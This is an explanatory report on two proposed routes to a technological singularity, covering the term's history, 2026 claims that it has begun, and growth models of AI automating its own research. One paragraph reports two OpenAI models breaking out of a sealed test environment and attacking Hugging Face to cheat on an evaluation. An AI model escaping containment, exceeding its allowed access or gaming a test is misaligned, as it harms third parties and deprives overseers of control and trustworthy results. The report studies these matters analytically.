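# Routes to a technological singularity: superintelligence or machine superiority across the economy

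## What a singularity is and the two proposed routes to it

A technological singularity is a supposed period in which technological or economic growth feeds on itself and far exceeds past rates. In the best-known account, people build a superintelligence, a machine smarter than any person, which then designs a better machine, and so on. Another account requires only that machines do most work better and more cheaply than people. An economy could then manufacture workers much as it manufactures trucks, and that alone might start the self-reinforcing growth.

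Superintelligence and machine superiority across the economy need not arrive together, and someone watching for one could easily miss the other. The question is also hard to discuss because people use "singularity" to mean at least four different things, and in 2026 several prominent people announced that it had already begun.

### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or behaves irregularly. The function 1/x has no value at zero and grows without limit as x shrinks towards it. The term's application to human history goes back to Ulam's (1958) obituary of a friend and fellow mathematician, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human life could not go on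 in its familiar form.

That account is a single sentence, in Ulam's words rather than von Neumann's, and it doesn't mention thinking machines. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no limit there, not even infinity. Taken literally, the phrase suggests unpredictability more than endless growth, but a secondhand report of a conversation is weak evidence of what von Neumann meant.

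*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that is far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because that work includes designing machines, an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

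In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) combined von Neumann's word "singularity" with Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and allowed that it might come from computer networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology as well as from AI. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, without any superhuman intellect. Vinge thought the superhuman intellect was essential, and that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Ulam's sentence and Vinge's comment on it already show the disagreement between the two routes.

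The futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. The book predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans with computers around 2045, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The economist John Quiggin reviewed the book in 2005 and has since republished the review in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). He identified Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years, as the key to Kurzweil's case. As Quiggin describes it, Kurzweil's argument extends a trend, whereas Good's described a mechanism.

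### Four meanings

Out of this history come four senses of the word:

1. Growth to infinity at a finite date. This is the strict mathematical sense. Some quantity, such as economic output or the capability of AI, follows a curve that has no finite value on a particular day.
2. A jump to a much higher growth rate. An economy moves from 3% a year to 30%, say, and may then stay there. Nothing becomes infinite.
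3. A horizon beyond which prediction fails. Vinge described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and thought science-fiction writers had run into it first, as an "opaque wall across the future".
4. The end of human control over events. A machine of Good's kind, Vinge argued, would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

These can easily occur separately. An economy that grows at a steady 30% a year is no harder to extrapolate than one that grows at 3%. People could lose control to machines even if the economy were not growing. A prediction horizon can also exist without a singularity, as it does for weather forecasts beyond a couple of weeks. The one firm connection is that a curve that reaches infinity on some date can't be used to forecast anything after that date.

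Vinge combined several of the senses when he wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". "Exponential" is the wrong word, because exponential growth never reaches infinity. Elsewhere in the paper, he described successive generations of machines arriving on "a still-shorter time scale". Growth of that kind is faster than exponential and can reach infinity.

Declarations about the singularity in 2026 draw on all of these ideas. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects several. Elon Musk made one in January. In August, Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st", but conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said instead that humanity was in its "foothills".

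The Collisons seem to have meant a jump in growth. Kahn reports that incorporations through Atlas, Stripe's service for setting up companies, more than doubled, that new sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and that the median new customer was earning 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. These figures are large for one payments company, but they cover only businesses that use Stripe, and a jump within a single year cannot show whether growth will keep accelerating or settle at a new level.

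It is less clear what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, means by the term. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he told a podcast in July 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined this as a threshold at which AI can improve itself and may prove difficult to control, but that definition is the reporter's. Altman titled a June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", and Fortune (2025) took it to place him among those who expect a slow or fairly slow takeoff. As Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, if the change begins while people are still in charge and daily life seems normal, then each new thing AI can do may count as a sign that the singularity has arrived. It is hard to see what evidence would count against such a claim.

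A few days before the podcast came out, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, concluded that no singularity had occurred. He was applying the control sense. The models were pursuing a task that people had set them and had formed no goals of their own, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, also rejected Altman's claim.

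In July Altman had said that we were already in the singularity, but by December he was putting humanity "on the eve of the singularity", in a podcast reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). This may be no more than loose wording. But his worries were now about prediction and control, and he wanted limits on how far AI may outstrip people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He also thought that GDP, the market value of everything an economy produces, "may go down" because AI would make things so cheap, even as people's lives got much better. That outcome would not count as a singularity if the term is defined by growth in measured GDP.

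In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark defined the singularity as a drastic speed-up of scientific and technical progress as a whole, to the point where people struggle to keep up (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). As evidence, he said that AI systems had contributed core insights to the solution of longstanding mathematical problems, that researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and that AI could increasingly operate laboratory equipment by itself. He also said that Anthropic's own researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

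This is another jump in growth, but in science instead of business. The cases show AI working at the frontier of several fields, which is a real change, but they do not measure how fast science as a whole is moving. Clark also quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models. This fits poorly with the rest of the lecture, which was largely a forecast for economists and policymakers with advice on preparing, because there would be little point in giving such a lecture if the models really had to be discarded.

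So the Collisons' claim that something jumped in January is compatible with Jackson's claim that nobody has lost control. Anyone testing the claim that the singularity has begun needs to know either which quantity is supposed to be growing and how fast, or who is supposed to have lost control of what.

### Two conditions and two routes

Superintelligence and machine superiority across the economy are both proposed causes of growth, so this report compares them by defining a singularity as a period of self-reinforcing growth at rates far above those of the past. In the strict special case, growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Such a period may or may not make the future unpredictable or cause humans to lose control.

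By the standard definition, popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. Economy-wide machine superiority means that machines do most paid tasks better and more cheaply than people, whether or not any machine is superintelligent.

The word "cheaply" is important here. A superintelligence that cost a million dollars an hour to run would transform some kinds of research but leave nearly every plumber and payroll clerk in place. A few thousand kinds of specialised machine, each slightly better than the average worker at one job and half the price, would give economy-wide machine superiority without any superintelligence. "Most" matters too, since it falls short of full automation, in which machines can do every task in a given activity and no human input limits it. Vinge's "weak superhumanity",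 a mind of human quality that simply runs very fast, is a borderline case, since a data centre full of such minds could plausibly belong under either heading.

On the superintelligence route, AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, proposing ideas, writing code and running experiments. They produce a better AI system, which does the next round of research better or faster. This feedback loop continues until AI far surpasses people, and the superintelligence then speeds up everything else. The early stages depend little on the wider economy and could in principle take place inside a few companies' data centres. To keep up the pace, each improvement in AI must yield enough further improvement, even though researchers, human or AI, tend to find the easy ideas first.

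In the other route, the feedback comes from investment. Firms today can buy more machines but can't manufacture more workers, so each additional machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output. Once machines can do the workers' jobs, this limit disappears. Some of the output can be invested in more machines, which produce more output to invest. This loop doesn't require machines more intelligent than a competent electrician. It does require many robots, mines, power stations and other physical capital, and machines must do enough of the work that the remaining human tasks don't hold up the rest.

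Vinge would have denied that the economic loop leads to a singularity. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, and "true technological unemployment" to arrive eventually, but he saw these as symptoms of an approaching singularity, whereas on the economic route automation causes it. He also sketched a future in which nothing ever "wakes up", hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the increasingly complex design work, and people enjoy a golden age that is also the end of progress. That sketch doesn't settle much, because it assumes that machines fail to take over the design work. If machines could do this work without being superintelligent, hardware need not level off for that reason.

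Each route can also help the other. A research loop might produce the machines that take over ordinary work, and the income from that work might pay for the chips the loop needs.

### Growth that speeds itself up

An economy that grows at a constant rate of about 3.5% a year doubles every 20 years, whether it is small or large. After 40 years it has quadrupled, and after a century it is 32 times its original size. With this exponential growth, the economy eventually becomes enormous, but its size is finite on every date.

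Runaway growth requires the growth rate to rise as the economy gets larger. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to the economy's size. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the second takes 10, the third 5, and so on. These times add up to 40 years, so the economy would double infinitely many times within 40 years.

| Year | Size if every doubling takes 20 years | Size if each doubling takes half as long as the last | Yearly growth rate in the accelerating case, at that moment |
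|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 5% |
| 30 | 2.8 | 4 | 10% |
| 35 | 3.4 | 8 | 20% |
| 37.5 | 3.7 | 16 | 40% |
| 40 | 4 | no finite value | no finite value |

In the accelerating case, the size after *t* years is 40/(40 − *t*), which grows without limit as *t* approaches 40, just as 1/x does as x approaches zero. For the first two decades the two economies are hard to tell apart. Growth can become explosive long before the economy's size approaches infinity. Economists often define explosive growth as 30% a year or more, and the accelerating economy reaches that rate a little over three years before year 40, when it is 12 times its original size.

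The economy cannot actually become infinite. After the twentieth doubling in the series, it would be about a million times its original size with 20 minutes left, and the next doubling would have to take 10 minutes. Nobody can build a power station or train an AI model in that time. Long before then, some input that nothing can replace, perhaps energy or the time it takes to build things, would have become a bottleneck. The model assumes that growth depends on size in the same way at every size. Since that assumption leads to an infinite economy, it must fail at some point before year 40.

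The arithmetic doesn't show when the relation will break. If it breaks after two doublings, the economy will have reached a growth rate of 10% a year, and if it breaks after five, 80%. The argument over Moore's law was similar. Quiggin pointed out in 2005 that no exponential trend lasts forever, and that on the trend of the time transistors would be smaller than atoms within about 15 years. Kurzweil answered that a new kind of computing would take over, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes. Neither thought transistors could keep shrinking forever, but they disagreed about whether anything would succeed them.

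Growth can also accelerate forever without output becoming infinite on any date, as it would if the growth rate rose by one percentage point every decade. A single jump in annual growth from 3% to 30%, with no acceleration afterwards, would multiply an economy's output by about 36,000 in 40 years. People living through that might see little practical difference between it and a strict mathematical singularity.

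A feedback loop slows down, holds steady or runs away depending on an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. If a bakery installs 1% more ovens, keeps the same bakers and gets 0.4% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to ovens is 0.4.

In a loop, the output adds to the input. Suppose a stock of machines builds more machines, ignoring wear and tear. If a 1% larger stock builds 1% more new machines each year, the elasticity is 1 and the stock grows at a constant rate. Below 1, the growth rate falls as the stock gets larger. Above 1, it rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the 40-year example the elasticity is 2. At 1.1 the stock still reaches infinity in theory, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, so if the first takes 20 years, the whole process takes about 300. Something could easily interrupt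 the growth in that time, so it matters a good deal how far above 1 the elasticity is and how long it stays there.

Quiggin's "knife-edge" is also an elasticity of 1, but it is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If computing gets 1% cheaper and people buy less than 1% more of it, total spending on it falls, and its share of the economy shrinks even as it spreads everywhere. Quiggin thinks this elasticity has stayed close to 1 for decades. In Quiggin's view, superintelligent agents would grow fast enough to take over the economy. In November 2026, however, Quiggin found it a bit more plausible that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged.

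For the research loop, the relevant elasticity is between the capability of AI systems and the speed at which they improve. For the economic loop, it is between the stock of machines and the output available to build more. If robots replaced the bakers in the bakery, 1% more ovens and 1% more robots would produce about 1% more bread. That puts the economic loop on the borderline, where growth may be very fast but the growth rate stays constant. To cross the borderline, the machines would have to raise productivity as well as their own numbers, most obviously by doing some of the inventing.

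## How AI research could speed itself up

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good bases his argument for an intelligence explosion on three premises: someone will build an ultraintelligent machine, it will surpass people at activities that include designing machines, and the machines it designs will be able to design better ones. Good concludes that human intelligence would be "left far behind" and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

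Good thought that building such a machine would require a better understanding of the brain, and he proposed a "subassembly" theory of it, modified from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that the theory would partly explain its behaviour. It is hard to dispute that designing machines is intellectual work. Good's argument is weaker where it moves from one better machine to an endless series of them, a step he asserted with the word "unquestionably". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied some of the missing reasoning. Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design, including itself. The same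 reasoning applies to its successor.

This guarantees a further improvement, but not a large one. Suppose the second machine is 10% more intelligent than the first, the third is 5% more intelligent than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine is then more intelligent than its designer, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

### How much each step has to yield

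Chalmers's own version has three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless something such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops this. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

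The last step depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which says that if a designer becomes more intelligent, the best system it can design becomes more intelligent by the same proportion. A machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can then build a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, and the percentage gain doesn't shrink with each generation. After 73 generations the newest machine is about a thousand times as intelligent as the first, if intelligence can be measured that way. Chalmers thought that denying this thesis was the most promising way to resist the argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which answered 26 commentaries on his original paper, he was mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated on the thesis.

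One difficulty is that whether an increase is "proportionate" depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially, because an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of those odds. The proportionality thesis could similarly be true on one scale of intelligence and false on another.

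Seventy-three generations might take a year or a millennium, so Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described in 1985. Suppose chip designers double the speed of computers every two years, and the designers are programs running on those computers. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would finish within four years. The machines need not become more intelligent for this to happen, and either explosion could occur without the other. Chalmers accepted that physical limits would keep both explosions finite, but saw little reason to think that human brains are near those limits.

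The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses some of its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which increase its capacity to think. The return is how much capacity it gains for each unit of thinking it reinvests. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its key number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron eventually caused. That day k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

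The reaction was this slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons, about 0.6%, came late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the same return per cycle can produce growth over a thousand times as fast if the cycle is shorter. Yudkowsky didn't intend the reactor as evidence about AI, but it shows that the speed of a feedback loop depends on both the return per cycle and the time each cycle takes.

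Yudkowsky then sketched three positions. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". This could happen if each further gain in performance takes exponentially more work. An AI that puts in a million units of work might then get back the base-10 logarithm of that, 6 units, and reinvesting those would raise the return only to 6.000003. If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy, and if k is far above 1, the result is an explosion.

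In support of the third position, Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently didn't require exponentially more natural selection. He also argued that people have never been able to use the proceeds of a discovery to get larger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could. The second point seems stronger, because evolution is an unguided process, and the difficulty of improving brains that way may be a poor guide to how hard engineers will find it to improve software. Yudkowsky himself called the evolutionary comparison heavily oversimplified.

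A k above 1 also doesn't guarantee that the growth rate will rise. The chain reaction in Fermi's reactor grew exponentially, with a constant doubling time. For the doubling time to shrink, either the return per cycle must rise or the cycles must get shorter.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants more than most sceptics do, accepting that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. Thorstad disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 model, for instance, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like this starts out very improbable, so its defenders need strong evidence for it, and showing that nothing rules it out isn't enough.

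Growth can also be very fast for a while and then stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which it would become infinite in 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by the end of the century. So even a good fit to past acceleration doesn't establish that the acceleration will last through many orders of magnitude.

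Another problem is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chip makers' research productivity fell eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014, and they kept Moore's law going only by adding more people and money. Thorstad sees no reason to expect AI research to be an exception.

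AI research probably has diminishing returns too. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as deleting duplicated text from training data. But in Thorstad's examples, the results of research, such as new drugs, don't do research themselves. When AI does AI research, each discovery adds to the workforce, so progress can accelerate even as productivity per researcher steadily falls, as long as the workforce grows fast enough. Chips show how large the difference could be. At one doubling every two years, Moore's law produced about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. If each had also doubled the number of chip researchers, the workforce would have grown two-million-fold, when eighteen-fold was enough to keep up the pace. This isn't a forecast, because real chip researchers also need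 factories, but it shows that diminishing returns alone don't rule out accelerating progress.

The population example is harder to answer. More people did produce more people, but growth still slowed for reasons that von Foerster's equation left out, such as smaller families. Some defenders have responded with weaker claims. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the philosophical critics, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that self-improvement could still change what AI systems can do quickly enough to matter for safety. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence has less force against this more modest claim. Thorstad separately treats weaker claims about economic growth as contentious but worth serious consideration.

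### The loop from human-level researchers

Economists and AI researchers now usually model a version that doesn't start with an ultraintelligent machine. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Their group includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

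The loop begins when AI systems can do the work of a good human AI researcher and the developer runs many copies of them. Training a model takes so much computation that the same chips can then run many copies of the finished model. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person up to eight hours. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would match a day's work by about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. The leading companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that an AI system at the level of an expert researcher would need about as much computation to run as today's models. This may be optimistic, since a model could well need to think for longer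 to do research at that level.

Automated AI researchers would look for better algorithms, training data and code. Their discoveries would strengthen the workforce for the next round of research in two ways. Models that need less computation to run would let the same chips support more researchers, and more efficient training would let the developer produce more capable ones on the same chips. At today's rate, efficiency improvements alone would expand a fully automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

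The loop can start with AI systems doing the research that are no smarter than the best people in the field. Superintelligence, if it comes, would be a result of the loop. Good's argument started with a machine that already surpassed human ability, so someone who accepted it could treat that machine's arrival as a warning. In the modern version, the loop may be well under way before anyone builds such a machine.

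The modern version also focuses on software, because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while factories need time to make a better chip. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the software loop could keep accelerating without any additional chips, although training time and the computing needs of experiments might slow it.

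### The growth law

Most of these models use an equation from the economics of innovation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and E the amount of research effort. Then

rate of improvement in A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number makes research only 52% faster, because people duplicate one another's work and some problems can't be solved until others are. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by 29%.

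With a fixed workforce, then, progress always slows. Full automation changes this because the researchers are themselves AI systems, and on a fixed stock of chips a doubling of efficiency doubles how many can run. E becomes proportional to A, and the equation reduces to

rate of improvement in A = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent 1+λ−β is the elasticity that determines whether a feedback loop slows down or accelerates, and it is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, where growth accelerates only if r is greater than 1. When research effort has been growing steadily, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

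If β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, then r is 1.2. When A doubles, ideas become harder to find, which cuts the growth rate by 29%, but the doubled workforce raises it by 52%, for a net rise of 7%. The elasticity is 1.1, as in the earlier example of machines that build machines, so all the doublings again finish within about 15 times the length of the first. If λ is only 0.35, then r is 0.7. The doubled workforce then raises the growth rate by only 27%, which doesn't make up for the 29% cut, and growth slows by about 10% with each doubling.

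To put dates on this, suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements have recently been doubling the efficiency of training about that fast. They work out an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of one set of estimates from past AI research.

| λ | β | r | Change in growth rate per doubling | First ten doublings | All doublings |
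|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | +31% | 18 months | 19 months |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.20 | +7% | 34 months | 67 months |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | none | 45 months | never finish |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −10% | 75 months | never finish |

The second row is an explosion in the strict mathematical sense, since A becomes infinite after about five and a half years, but progress speeds up slowly for a long time. After ten doublings, when software is a thousand times as efficient as at the start, it is improving only twice as fast. Reaching ten times the original pace would take five years and a ten-billion-fold gain in efficiency. If software cannot improve that much, progress never becomes ten times as fast, even though r stays above 1 until software nears its limits.

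The last row is a fizzle by the same standard, yet it produces a thousandfold improvement in a little over six years. A great deal of progress can therefore happen when r < 1, and r > 1 may not produce anything people would notice as an explosion.

In Chan and colleagues' example, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. That time depends on β as well as r, because the growth rate rises with A to the power λ−β, which equals β × (r−1). A larger β therefore means faster acceleration at the same r. If β were 0.5 and r still 1.39, the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. Their λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Tadepalli and Ord both restrict λ to 1 or less, reasoning that researchers get in each other's way.

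On the other hand, the example starts from today's pace, though a company that had just added millions of AI researchers to its thousands of human ones would presumably speed up at once. With λ at 0.6, a thousandfold larger workforce would do research 63 times as fast from the first day, if it didn't have to wait for experiments.

### More researchers or better ones

It isn't clear what A should measure. If A is the efficiency of running models, its effect on E is straightforward, because halving the compute each AI researcher needs doubles the number that can run. But the available estimates of r mostly come from the efficiency of training models, and a more capable model isn't obviously worth any particular number of less capable ones. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, but call this potentially questionable.

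Ord points out that a model in which A is efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which more and more researchers of the same quality work on a problem, rather than an intelligence explosion. He takes it as a lower limit on what could happen, since the researchers could also choose to make themselves smarter whenever that worked better.

Tadepalli similarly objects that the standard model implies some number of first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative divides research into many tasks and distinguishes efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing produces on the tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do at all. In this model, the share that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so AI research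 never becomes fully automated.

Progress can still accelerate, but only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI labour accumulates on the automated tasks while the remaining human tasks limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Each has its own r, and the smaller one determines whether progress accelerates. Tadepalli's simulations end in self-sustaining acceleration 49% of the time, and the pace of efficiency gains is the largest source of uncertainty.

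This removes one apparently strong objection to the loop, that some part of AI research will always need a person. The outcome depends on how quickly the human part shrinks. But the condition is harder to meet than r > 1 in the simpler model, since a surplus of cheap AI labour can't make up for slow progress on the tasks AI can't yet do. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments.

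### How fast and how far

An actual explosion would start with some jump in speed and end at some limit. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) added both to the growth law in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They simulated the period after full automation many times, varying three quantities: the immediate speed-up of software progress (between 2 and 32 times), the value of r at full automation (between 0.4 and 3.6), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. As software approaches those limits, r falls, so every simulated explosion eventually dies out.

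They concluded that there was roughly a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and roughly a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, to which both chips and software contributed, but in the simulated explosion software alone has to produce that progress. According to Forethought, the "effective" computing power behind the leading models, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, had recently been doubling about every three months. At that pace, three years of progress is twelve doublings, or a factor of about 4,000, and ten years is forty doublings, or a factor of about a trillion.

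The 20% therefore depends heavily on whether software can become roughly a trillion times as efficient on the same hardware, which nobody knows. To estimate the limit, Davidson asked various people how far efficiency could rise above that of the human brain, then had others review the answers. In a discussion of the paper, he accepted that the uncertainty about the limits is much wider than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. It would presumably make early stalls more likely too, since the limits could also be lower than the simulations allowed.

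The immediate speed-up may matter as much as r. If r is 1.2, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, and β is 0.5, the loop alone would make progress ten times as fast only after a ten-billion-fold gain in efficiency. An eightfold jump on the first day would provide most of that tenfold speed-up. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective computing power doubling every day or so, but notes that technical or human bottlenecks could keep progress well below that.

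### The time it takes to go round the loop

Under the growth law, growth that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity at a finite date. Tadepalli's two conditions likewise hold for both outcomes at once. Ord shows that this link comes from the form of the equation. If A improves at a rate proportional to A × log A, its growth rate rises forever, but A is finite on every date. This could happen if AI researchers learned from one another, so that each became slightly more productive as their total number grew.

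That exception is narrow. More generally, Ord points out that the growth law treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in efficiency immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, researchers must design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

Suppose each generation's ability equals the previous generation's ability plus its square. If ability instead grew continuously from 1, at a rate equal to its square, it would become infinite after one unit of time. In separate generations, ability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, which takes fifteen months at three months per generation. But only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability never becomes infinite.

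For capability to reach infinity in a finite time, infinitely many generations must fit into that time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough. If the first generation lasted a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, they would all finish within two years. If they instead lasted a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they would never all finish, because the sum of those fractions grows without limit. If the generation time does shrink fast enough, even a fixed improvement per generation is enough for capability to reach infinity.

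Ord doubts that this can happen in reality. Some loops take decades, such as replacing the machines that print today's chips, while others take months, such as finding a better way to train a model. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of improvements unless it changed the underlying model. Chan and colleagues say the longest current training runs take three months or more, although developers can also improve a trained model without starting again.

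Even with a minimum generation time, progress could accelerate if each generation brought a larger proportional gain than the last. If the proportional gain stays about the same, growth settles at a constant rate. Ord finds this plausible and describes an explosion in phases. Progress first grows at the rate human researchers can sustain, then accelerates as AI takes over and the generation time falls towards machine speed. It then continues at a much higher but steady rate, and finally levels off as it approaches a ceiling. That ceiling could come from the available data, silicon chips or neural networks as a method, well before any limit on intelligence itself.

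*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle limits the loop's speed, and that rising research difficulty can end a period of self-amplification. The model's threshold, much like r, is based on the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which research gets harder, and the loop need not cross it at any particular level of AI capability. If companies learn from each other's improvements, AI research as a whole can cross the threshold even when no single company does, in which case checking the companies one by one would miss it.

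An explosion in the strict mathematical sense would be difficult to recognise from its early stages, because a growth rate can keep rising forever without anything becoming infinite. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the relation between ability and improvement throughout the future, which past data can't establish. Some measures can also become infinite without much happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes goes to infinity as its reliability on a set of tasks rises to 100%, but a machine that never makes a mistake on routine office work needn't be superintelligent.

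Ord's result counts against a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but much less against a period of very rapid growth. If AI only sped up the existing course of research tenfold, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

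## What could stall the research loop

Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that ideas were getting harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The same trend in AI software would stall the research loop only if the difficulty grew faster than the AI workforce.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which research consists of writing papers. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. If instead each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second takes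 three papers and a month and a half, and all the doublings finish within eight months. The threshold between these outcomes is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, which is where r, the return to research, equals 1.

### How quickly software ideas run out

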